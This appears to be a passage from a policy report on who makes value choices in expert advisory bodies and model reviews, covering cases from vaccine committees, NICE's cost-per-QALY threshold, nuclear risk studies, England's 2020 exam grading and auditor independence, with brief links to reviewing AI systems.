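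Experts quoted in that report say that nothing prevents Kennedy from appointing a new committee by the proper procedure, though his lawyer told the appeals court that any new committee would face another lawsuit. The CDC invited nominations at the end of October. In August, Trump signed an executive order that put a task force of agency heads in charge of planning changes to childhood vaccination. Mint's *Trump Officials to Miss His Vaccine Recommendation Deadline* reports that the task force was about to miss its 8 November deadline. The balance rule stopped the government from using the committee it had restacked, and no working committee has taken its place.

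### Air-pollution advisers under four administrations

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee reviews the evidence for the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) limits on common pollutants. If the EPA's administrator proposes a limit that differs in an important respect from the committee's advice, the Clean Air Act requires an explanation. In 2008, for example, the committee had recommended an ozone limit of 60 to 70 parts per billion, but the George W. Bush administration set it at 75 and had to defend the difference in public. Administrators don't have to explain a difference if the committee agrees with them, which gives them a reason to care who sits on it.

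In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, Trump's first EPA administrator, barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said that members of three boards had received $77 million in such grants over three years and that advisers should be independent of the agency. The worry was reasonable, since a scientist who needs the next grant might hesitate to criticise the agency. But outside experts judge the proposals for many of these grants before the EPA awards them, and the rule mostly removed academics while still allowing scientists who worked for the industries the EPA regulates.

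In 2020, a federal district judge in New York struck down the rule because the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for it. The federal appeals court in Washington reached a similar conclusion that year because the EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier view that ordinary ethics rules could deal with grants. Neither court held that a government may never exclude grant holders, and the rulings did not reinstate scientists who had already left.

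A third case concerned whether courts could enforce the balance rule. Courts had long disagreed about this, and in 1989 three appeals judges in Washington wrote three different opinions on a food safety committee. In March 2020 the appeals court in Boston held that judges could review whether the EPA's committees were fairly balanced, and Murphy relied on that decision six years later. But the decision also allows agencies to strike many different balances, so a government that follows the procedure and appoints qualified people still has wide discretion.

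Joe Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, used that discretion in March 2021. He dismissed every member of both boards, saying that he needed to restore scientific integrity after the previous administration had excluded grant holders and disbanded a panel of specialists on fine particles. Dismissed members could apply again. Two of them sued, arguing that the new boards had no members from industry. They lost, and Malone and Malone, in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, ask why Kennedy's similar action had a different result. The results differed partly because Regan invited public nominations before making his appointments, and his appointees' expertise in the subject wasn't seriously in doubt. But his critics were right that he had removed his predecessor's advisers all at once. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed Regan's appointees, saying that it wanted to reverse the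 politicisation of the boards.

Administrations of both parties have replaced whole boards of advisers, and each has said it was restoring independence or integrity. They cited the advisers' ties and the previous government's conduct. None said it wanted advisers who would demand more, or less, evidence before calling a pollutant dangerous.

The limit on fine particles, which come from engines, power plants and fires, shows how much a change of members can matter. In 2019, with the specialist panel gone, most members of the clean-air committee supported keeping the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. The chair, Louis Anthony Cox, wanted stronger proof that lowering exposure would save lives. In 2022 Regan's committee agreed that 12 was too high, and most of its members recommended 8 to 10. The EPA chose 9 in 2024. New studies had appeared by then, so the change of members doesn't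 explain the whole difference. But the law requires "an adequate margin of safety", and how much proof to require before tightening a limit is the value choice that Rudner described. Someone who read only the two recommendations could easily have thought that only the science had changed.

### How NICE came to put a price on a year of life

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), founded in 1999, judges whether new medicines are worth their price to the National Health Service (NHS). It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, so a drug that gives a patient four extra years at half of full health provides two QALYs. If the drug costs £50,000 more than existing treatment, the extra cost is £25,000 per QALY. When NICE recommends a medicine, the NHS in England must normally fund it.

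For about two decades NICE usually accepted medicines that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and wanted extra reasons to approve anything above that, especially above £30,000. This range emerged from the early decisions of NICE's committees, and NICE's leaders set it out publicly in 2004. Parliament never voted on it. In 2008 a committee of MPs complained that the range had no basis in research and no direct link to the NHS budget.

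The economist Anthony Culyer, a former vice-chair of NICE, argued with colleagues in 2007 that NICE should search for the threshold instead of setting it. If Parliament fixes the budget, each new medicine displaces other care, and the right threshold depends on how much health that care would have produced, which makes choosing it partly an empirical question. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York later estimated that the NHS was producing an extra QALY for about every £13,000 it spent. On that estimate, a drug that provides 1,000 QALYs for £30 million displaces care that would have provided about 2,300. Patients who want the drug can campaign for it, but it is hard to identify who would lose other care as a result.

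Drug companies reply that NICE never adjusted the range for inflation. What cost £30,000 in 1999 would cost well over £50,000 in 2025. The threshold had therefore become stricter in real terms, but this doesn't show that the old level was right or that the NHS had become worse at producing health elsewhere. The York estimate also has weaknesses, because it relies on spending data from around 2008 and on assumptions about how deaths relate to illness. Neither side's evidence settles whether a QALY for someone who is dying should count for more than other QALYs, as NICE has at times accepted.

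### The medicines agreement of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 the British and American governments announced an agreement on medicines. Britain would raise NICE's threshold range to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, pay 25% more for new medicines and limit the rebates companies owe the NHS on their sales. The United States would exempt British medicines from new tariffs. NICE expected the higher threshold to let it approve three to five more medicines or uses a year. The British government also moved to give the health secretary a new power to direct NICE on the standard threshold. NICE's committees would still decide on each medicine.

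There is a good case that this was proper democratic control. How much of a public budget should go to new drugs instead of nurses or mental health care is a political question, and voters cannot remove NICE's committees, whereas the health secretary answers to Parliament and can lose office. The new range is also public, so an opposition MP can ask why it went up by £5,000. NICE had chosen its own threshold for two decades, so it was poorly placed to object that politicians were interfering with science.

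Critics see pressure from industry and a foreign government behind the new range. Trump had threatened heavy tariffs on imported medicines and complained that other rich countries paid too little for drugs. In September 2025 the American company Merck cancelled a £1 billion research centre in London, and other firms paused investments in Britain. Ministers agreed the new range in a trade negotiation before they had the legal power to impose it on NICE. If Claxton's estimate is roughly right, a medicine at the new upper limit that provides 1,000 QALYs for £35 million would displace about 2,700 QALYs elsewhere, unless the Treasury provides extra money for it.

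Both descriptions can be accurate. Ministers were the right people to decide how much the NHS should pay, but tariffs and investment are poor evidence of what a year of health is worth to patients. They may still be legitimate reasons, since exports also fund public services, but ministers should then say how much care they are willing to give up for them. MPs can demand an answer because the government is responsible for the figure. That would have been harder if ministers had quietly appointed a NICE board that preferred £35,000.

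### Who made the value choice?

Suppose a review panel recommends that a grid controller's yearly chance of a blackout be at most one in 100,000, but the minister wants a limit of one in 10,000. If she overrules the panel publicly, people can see both limits and know that she chose the second. CDC director Rochelle Walensky publicly overruled her advisers in September 2021. The CDC's vaccine advisory committee, ACIP, voted 9 to 6 against COVID-19 boosters for people whose jobs exposed them to the virus, and within hours she recommended the boosters anyway. Anyone could see the vote, the arguments and who made the final decision.

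O'Neill's January 2026 schedule partly passes this test, because the memorandum named the officials behind it and gave reasons. But Kennedy had already replaced the committee, and O'Neill didn't even consult the new one, so parents had no official independent advice to compare with his decision.

If the minister dismisses the panel, everyone will know, but she may never have to mention the blackout limit. Kennedy's stated reason for the dismissals was conflicts of interest, so parents did not learn from it how many hepatitis B infections would justify a universal dose at birth. A government can also make choices by default if it leaves the panel empty. The insurers' delay in covering the new flu vaccine looks like a procedural accident, though Kennedy could have tried to prevent it.

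Restacking the panel hides the value choice best. The minister appoints people who already think one in 10,000 is enough, and they report her preference as an expert finding. The 8 to 3 vote on hepatitis B looked like any earlier ACIP vote, and a parent who hadn't followed the dismissals couldn't tell whether the evidence had changed or only the voters. Some turnover is unavoidable, and a government may sincerely think its predecessor's panel was biased. Staggered terms and open nominations would at least make a wholesale change slower and easier to notice.

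Changing a panel's remit can be as open as a public override or almost as hidden as restacking the panel. The minister could tell the panel to assume a limit of one in 10,000 and check only whether the controller meets it. If she publishes the instruction, critics know whom to blame, as they do with NICE's new range. Otherwise, the panel will truthfully report that the controller passes, and readers won't know that she set the limit. Even a published instruction may be forgotten. In ten years, a patient who hears that NICE has approved a drug is unlikely to connect the decision with a trade agreement.

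American law does little to encourage officials to overrule their advisers openly instead of replacing them. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA administrator to explain why he rejects his advisers' recommendations, but it lets him replace the advisers first. ACIP's votes help determine what insurers must cover, which gives officials a reason to seek control of the committee. Murphy held that the CDC must at least consider ACIP's advice before it changes the vaccine schedule, but he left open whether a director may depart from that advice, as Walensky did.

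## What have independent reviews of official models found?

Advisers who keep their jobs can still overlook a value choice deep inside a model. Outsiders later closely examined several of the models that governments had used to judge reactors, grade students and award rail contracts. The closest precedent for the grid specification, which limits the yearly chance of a blackout, is an American attempt to calculate how often a nuclear reactor would melt down.

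### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. No commercial reactor of the main American type had melted down, so the frequency of meltdowns couldn't be estimated from past cases. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought his team could calculate it from the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, this reasoning persuaded Stephen Hanauer, an official at the commission, but he still wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

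The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward through what could follow. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a pump that doesn't run, and works back to its possible causes. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the results for the paths that end in a meltdown. If an accident needs three failures, each with a probability of one in 100, its probability is one in a million if the failures are independent, but may be far higher if one fire could cause all three.

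The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The NRC announced that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of a fatal injury from a reactor accident. The study's fault trees and event trees served the same purpose as a world model in guaranteed safe AI, and people could easily read the numbers as a guarantee.

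Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that dealt with nuclear regulation, asked for a new summary because he thought the existing one gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC instead set up a review group of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis. Saul Levine, the NRC's head of research, had helped lead the study, yet he and Lewis redrafted the group's charter and proposed its members. The group included both critics and defenders of the study, and Lewis later told the NRC that its commissioners had never tried to influence the group. NRC staff, the industry and outside critics gave evidence over the following year.

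Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method and criticised much of its execution. One example concerned the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, the chance of losing all three would be one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If one failure in 100 affected every rod, it would be one in a million (10⁻⁶). Rasmussen's team didn't know which was closer to the truth, so it multiplied the two figures and took the square root:

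√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

That is one in a billion. An ordinary average of the same two figures gives about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure that produced the one-in-a-billion figure "boggles the mind".

Rasmussen's team had claimed that its overall probability was right to within a factor of five. The reviewers were sure this range was too narrow, but couldn't say how wide it should be or even whether the estimate was too high or too low. The team had overestimated the risk by giving operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, but had also underestimated it by dismissing fires and earthquakes too readily. The largest reactors had run for a combined 300 years without a meltdown, but by the 3/n rule that shows with 95% confidence only that a reactor's yearly chance of one is below about one in 100. A review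 for the electricity industry had reached similar conclusions on most points, although *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* calls the study's risk figures most likely pessimistic.

Some faults were plain mistakes. According to the study, radioactive strontium leaking into a fairly small river would stay well below the permitted concentration. The reviewers redid the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the permitted concentration.

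Lewis and colleagues also found a value choice in the executive summary. The summary compared deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from car crashes, drowning and hurricanes, but counted only people who would die soon after a reactor accident. The team had calculated later deaths from cancer but left them out. People who commented on the draft had asked for the graphs to be labeled "early fatalities", but the staff kept "fatalities". Lewis and colleagues called this an egregious failure to respond. They thought it would be wrong to simply add the later deaths to the early ones, and equally wrong to omit them. They didn't say how much a death from cancer 20 years later should count.

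Their wider advice could make such choices harder to catch. They complained that "social commentary" about whether nuclear power was acceptable had corrupted the technical review, and wanted future reviewers to separate the two from the start. That makes sense for questions about control rods, but someone who objects to a graph because it leaves out cancer deaths is making both a technical and a moral point, and a regulator could easily classify the objection as social commentary.

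### What the NRC did with the review

The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979. In a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Staff had to send the review to everyone known to have received the study, include it with any further copies, and find out which licensing decisions had relied on the study's numbers. The NRC continued to support the study's method, mainly for comparing one kind of accident with another.

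Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important causes of risk, and the reviewers had complained that the NRC paid too little attention to these causes. The study's ranking of dangers turned out to be more useful than its estimate of the total risk. A reviewer of the grid controller might likewise learn more from which failures contribute most to the blackout figure than from the figure itself.

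The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission made outside review more formal for the successor study. In June 1989, it appointed a special committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act to examine the draft.

### Sizewell B and the level of tolerable risk

Lewis and colleagues treated the acceptability of a risk separately from its size. In Britain, a public inquiry considered both. The state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build an American-style reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk, and Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, heard the case for and against it. Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* lists safety criteria, accident probabilities and the computer modelling of the plant among the subjects he examined. Objectors could question the board's experts in public, which few critics of a government model get to do.

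Layfield (1986) reported after four years in *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*, which was 3,000 pages long (*Panel Backs New British Reactor*, The Scientist). He recommended building the reactor and wanted HSE to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public could debate them. HSE did so in 1988, 13 years before it proposed its limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

The public debate about what risk is tolerable came too late to affect the decision on Sizewell. Hansard (1987), the record of Parliament, shows that in January 1987 the MP Simon Hughes asked whether HSE could consult the public before MPs debated the inquiry's report. The government approved the reactor in March, having decided that its risk was tolerable. In December a minister told Parliament that HSE planned to publish its discussion document in the new year (Hansard, 1987).

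The question of who should set the level is open again. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argues that the government, rather than individual regulators, must define a national standard for tolerable risk. Ministers would then have to answer for the number, as they do for NICE's threshold. But the review proposes this change to correct what it regards as an overly conservative culture, which implies that it also favours tolerating more risk.

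### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 ministers cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. For A-levels, which decide most university places in England, teachers instead gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual expected teachers to be generous, so it built a model to adjust their grades.

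For a large class, the model did not use the teachers' grades. It took the school's results from recent years, adjusted them for the current students' earlier exam results, and assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If a school had 20 physics students and no recent class had earned an A*, the top grade, the best student couldn't get one, however good she was, unless this class had done markedly better in its earlier exams. In very small classes, which are more common at private schools, Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades.

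There was a respectable argument for keeping grades stable, because if an A becomes much easier to get in one year, students from other years lose out when they compete for the same jobs and courses. Teachers' grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths. But the model put the physics student at a disadvantage to protect people in other years, and statistics couldn't show whether it should have.

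Ofqual tested 11 models by checking how well each would have predicted the 2019 results. This was a reasonable test of whether a model could reproduce a normal year, but it couldn't show whether each grade would go to the right student, because teachers hadn't ranked their students in 2019.

The Royal Statistical Society (RSS), the professional body for British statisticians, tried to review the model before Ofqual used it. Witherspoon wrote to the regulator on 9 April (*RSS alerts Ofqual to the statistical issues relating to exam grading*, 2020). The society thought Ofqual's technical advisory group had too few independent members and offered two of its Fellows. Ashby and Witherspoon, two of the society's officers, recalled that Ofqual would consider the Fellows only if they accepted a confidentiality agreement. According to Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, the society said the agreement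 would have gagged them for five years. The society refused the terms, and the Fellows never joined the group.

Ofqual's chair, Taylor (2020), replied by letter that the society had misdescribed the agreement and that Ofqual had given it assurances on 3 July. He argued that the agreement stopped members from disclosing confidential information shared in the group but left them free to comment on the model (quoted in Research Live's *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*). This distinction would be hard to apply, because a statistician who learned from confidential test results that the model treated some students badly could say that she disliked it but might not be able to say why.

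The Royal Statistical Society set out its concerns on 6 August in its *RSS EPAG statement on grade adjustment in 2020 examinations in the UK* (2020), and stressed that it had been raising them since Ofqual's earliest consultations. Students received their results a week later, and the model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. After four days of protests, the government gave students their teachers' grades, or the model's where those were higher. In September an opposition peer, Lord Watson, claimed in the House of Lords that the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment had also warned ministers and Ofqual two weeks before the results (Hansard, *Education*, 2020).

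The RSS had asked for an official review on 14 August, the day after the results. Humpherson (2020), in *Review of statistical models used for grading 2020 exam results*, replied for the Office for Statistics Regulation on 18 August, after the model had been dropped. In March 2021 his office reported on all four nations of the UK and judged that officials had put too much confidence in a model's ability to simultaneously predict every student's grade, maintain national standards and avoid disadvantaging any group. That comes close to saying that someone should have chosen openly between these aims. The education secretary had publicly made part of that choice by asking for a stable spread of grades, but few families could have worked out from his instruction how it would affect a strong student at a weak school.

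### The rail contract and the registers of models

In August 2012 the Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin to run trains on the West Coast main line. Bidders had to offer a loan that would protect taxpayers if the franchise failed, and officials used a model to set its size. They confused figures that included inflation with figures that didn't, so the loan came out too small. Virgin sued, and officials found the mistakes only while preparing their defence. In October the transport secretary cancelled the award.

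Civil service leaders then asked Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, to review how departments checked their models. He was independent of the transport department but not of the government. He published his final report, *Review of quality assurance*, in March 2013. His first recommendation, reproduced in ICAEW's *Lessons for the private sector*, was that every "business critical" model should have appropriate checks on its inputs, methodology and outputs. He also wanted departments to report publicly on what they did.

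Some departments responded quickly. The Ministry of Defence's *Business critical models* (2014) introduces one of the lists that followed, and the Government Actuary's Department's *The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years* describes a burst of activity immediately after the review. But when Parliament's auditors checked again nine years after the review, the results were poor. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models on departments' registers and found no public information about 45 of the 75 models it sampled. Only nine of the 17 departments it surveyed had published their registers. It also found six different definitions of "business critical", so officials in one department could leave out a model that another would have listed.

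Macpherson's kind of checking would probably have caught the inflation mistake, but it would have been less likely to prompt anyone to ask how much of the risk of a failed franchise taxpayers should carry.

### Routine checks in banks

Large American banks routinely check their models. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance telling them to have each important model examined by people who had not built it and didn't depend on it. These validators assess the theory and the data, and compare predictions with results. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 4% do, a validator can find out within a few years. Nobody checking for meltdowns has that advantage. But validators usually take the bank's appetite for risk as given, because its board sets it. They can show that a model predicts defaults accurately without asking whether the bank should turn away so many people who would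 have repaid.

On 17 April 2026 three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve expects the new version to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another of the three, stressed that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 guide for examiners of credit-scoring models among several documents that regulators also withdrew.

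The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). So the most established system of model review in American business has no official guidance for the models that are hardest to check. Banks may still validate their models because a bad one can lose them money, whereas the maker of a grid controller might lose nothing if the controller cuts off the valley.

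### Which faults the reviewers caught

Reviewers dealt most easily with plain mistakes. The strontium and inflation errors were hard to deny once someone with the figures and a reason to check them had redone the calculation. Understated uncertainty took more judgement to assess. Lewis and colleagues could show that an uncertainty range of a factor of five was too narrow, but the industry's reviewers could still argue about whether the estimate was too high or too low.

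Value choices came to light, but seldom because technical reviewers looked for them. Members of the public and other commenters objected to the reactor summary's death counts before Lewis's group existed. A lawyer raised the question of tolerable risk at Sizewell, after an inquiry in which objectors had taken part. In 2020 the choice was partly public from the start, but it became a national argument only when students received their results. A reviewer whose task is to find errors can finish the job without mentioning a value choice. The record probably also makes reviewers look more effective than they are, because these cases are well known for the disputes they caused. A comparison like this can't include any value choice that nobody noticed in the 962 models on the British registers.

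The people who did notice could usually relate the result to their own lives. A student, for example, knew what grade her teachers had expected. But families in the valley would need a reviewer to tell them what else the controller could do, preferably before it was running. The RSS wrote to Ofqual four months before the results, when the model would have been easy to change. By the time the official review began, the government had already abandoned the model and universities were having to find places for students they had turned down.

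Early access is of limited use if reviewers may not discuss what they learn from it. Lewis's group saw internal memos in which Rasmussen's staff discussed collecting only evidence that quality inspections at reactors worked. The staff rejected that approach but later left a section on inspections out of their report, and one of them defended the omission on the grounds that opponents could have misused the facts. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called this dishonest. Lewis's group described the episode in its own report and found the charge baseless, though it strongly disapproved of the staff for considering selective evidence. One member, Frank von Hippel, dissociated himself from that part of the group's report in a footnote. Readers could see the evidence and the disagreement and judge for themselves.

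Critics outside such a group often have much less information. When the same campaign group later published a report criticizing the risk studies of individual plants, advisers to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out that its author had seen only summaries, not the underlying analyses. The NRC's *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"* records their advice to make those analyses easier for the public to obtain.

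Makers of AI systems also ask evaluators for confidentiality. For the grid controller, an agreement like Ofqual's could cover even the hours of power the valley loses under each rule the author considered, although those figures would not help an attacker. Before signing, a reviewer could ask for the right to publish them, and would learn something if the maker refused.

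## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

If a reviewer refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement, the maker of the grid controller can look for another who will. In most markets for outside checks, the firm under review chooses and pays the checker, so checkers who want repeat business have a reason to go easy on their clients. Researchers have studied how much this matters for pollution auditors, credit rating agencies and advisers on new drugs. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a team of economists changed the rules for some plants but not for others.

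### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 many of Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files false reports, and an audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

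*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants in two industrial regions for the new system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money they had raised. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

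The engineers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, and these back-checks showed how unreliable the usual audits were. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the engineers found 19% there. Anyone who saw only the audit reports might have thought that the plants were cleaning up just enough to comply.

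Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, where 14% of the engineers' readings fell, so some false reporting continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on recruiting more honest firms.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely threatened severe penalties for smaller violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power over 70% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the excess was below 50%. The size of the average reduction is uncertain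 because it depends partly on a few control plants with extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Which part of the package worked

The plants that got the new rules were chosen at random, so the rules very likely caused the difference. The experiment can't show which rule mattered most, because the treated plants got random assignment of auditors, the central pool, the fixed fee and the back-checks together. Duflo and colleagues think the rules depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, she would profit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks.

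The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, which gives some separate evidence about its effect. Reported pollution then jumped at the treated plants but hardly changed at the others. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed for the treated plants at the same time. A government that copied only the central pool would therefore be guessing about which part of the Gujarat scheme worked. It would also be guessing about the long run, because two years may be too short for the engineers and auditors to start colluding.

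A further limit, which matters more for AI specifications, is that no measurement can show whether a value choice is right, such as setting the threshold for a blackout at an hour. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, were checking conformance, so a second engineer could test their work by measuring the same chimney.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid the agencies, and they wanted accurate ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

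Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more reason to want a better rating.

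Moody's ratings are the control group, since a change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings. Some other change at S&P in 1974 could explain the increase, though it would also have to explain why only those bonds gained. A bigger problem is that a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switches and reports that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once they charged issuers. The paper suggests this is because issuers share private information with an agency they have a contract with. S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low because its analysts lacked that information.

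The two studies are compatible, because a fee could both buy a more generous judgement and give the agency better information. Other comparisons don't favour either way of paying. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared S&P and Fitch, which issuers pay, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. They found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Covitz, at the Federal Reserve, used about 2,000 rating changes to test whether agencies served their clients or protected their own reputations, and found little sign that conflicts of interest mattered much.

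Reputation seems to have been a weaker safeguard for the complex debt packages that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of two teams at the same rating agency. The team that monitored these packages judged them more accurately than the team that rated them for clients, and disagreements between the teams predicted later downgrades. Because the teams shared an employer, commercial pressure is a likely cause of the rating team's less accurate judgements.

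### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Many of these experts have worked for drug companies. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Two earlier studies had found no significant link between members' financial ties and their votes, but they used far less data.

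FDA advisory committee members whose only ties were to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour that members with no ties had. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and none of its competitors, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If an untied member has a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, these ratios correspond to chances of 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no detectable difference in voting from untied members. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) adds that members who took speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely than untied members to favour the sponsor.

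A plausible explanation is that an expert with several clients can risk displeasing one of them. If so, rules should focus more on how much a reviewer depends on a single company than on whether she has ever taken money from the industry. However, the odds ratio for members with ties to both sides was 1.16, and its published p-value implies a 95% range of about 0.77 to 1.75. That range includes 1.49, so the two groups may not differ.

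These ties also weren't random, because companies tend to invite scientists who already like their drug to join their advisory boards. Those scientists might have voted for the drug without any payment. A regulator that wants fewer predictable votes may not care whether the support or the payment came first, because removing these members would work either way. Making them give up the fee would work only if the fee had changed their minds.

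### Capture without bribery

People who never take money from a company can still come to see things its way. If the grid reviewers and the maker's engineers all learned from the same teachers to judge a network by total household-hours lost, nobody may think to ask about the valley. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, pass on a warning that AI evaluators and company staff often share friends and ideas about risk, which could produce a "monoculture". Gujarat's remedies would do little about this, because a back-checker with the same training would probably miss the same thing.

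The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a report on the FDA's committees, uses the term "intellectual bias" for convictions that members bring with them. Such bias is much harder to regulate than a financial conflict, because an expert can list her shares on a form but may not know which of her assumptions she picked up in graduate school.

Hopes of a future job are also hard to declare. In a small field, the company under review may be one of the few places where a reviewer could use her skills for twice the pay. She could stay on good terms with it by asking fewer awkward questions, without falsifying anything. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators who own shares in the company and would stop review bodies from selling it advice, but neither rule covers a job she hasn't been offered. A waiting period before she could join the company would help, but it would discourage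 some good reviewers from applying.

The third mechanism is dependence on the company for access. A reviewer who will need the maker's logs again next year has a reason to soften this year's criticism. Even an auditor with official powers can have trouble getting data. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general asked the state unemployment agency for data from an algorithmic system. The agency relied on an outside developer to handle such requests and failed to provide complete and timely data, which delayed later audits.

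Representatives of the public can have conflicts of interest too. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note that the agency has given less attention to these representatives' conflicts than to those of the scientists. Some of the representatives are active in advocacy groups that drug companies help fund. A residents' association in the valley could have a similar conflict if the controller's maker paid for its office.

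### What strict exclusion would cost

Banning anyone with a tie to the company could exclude knowledgeable reviewers. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, a legal research centre at George Mason University, makes the standard objection that the knowledge that makes someone a good FDA adviser also makes drug companies want to hire her. A committee without ties might know less about the drug. The rule that kept holders of Environmental Protection Agency grants off the agency's committees had a similar drawback, since it mostly removed academics.

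Part of the evidence for this objection shows only that the ties do limited harm. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports on research that found little practical effect on the outcome of votes. Another analysis looked at 86 meetings between 2008 and 2014 attended by members whose outside connections could cast doubt on their impartiality. Excluding those members would never have reversed the result, though it would have produced one tied vote and generally made the votes slightly more favorable to the product. These findings don't contradict Pham-Kanter, because a few biased votes rarely change a large majority, though they could matter a good deal on a panel of five.

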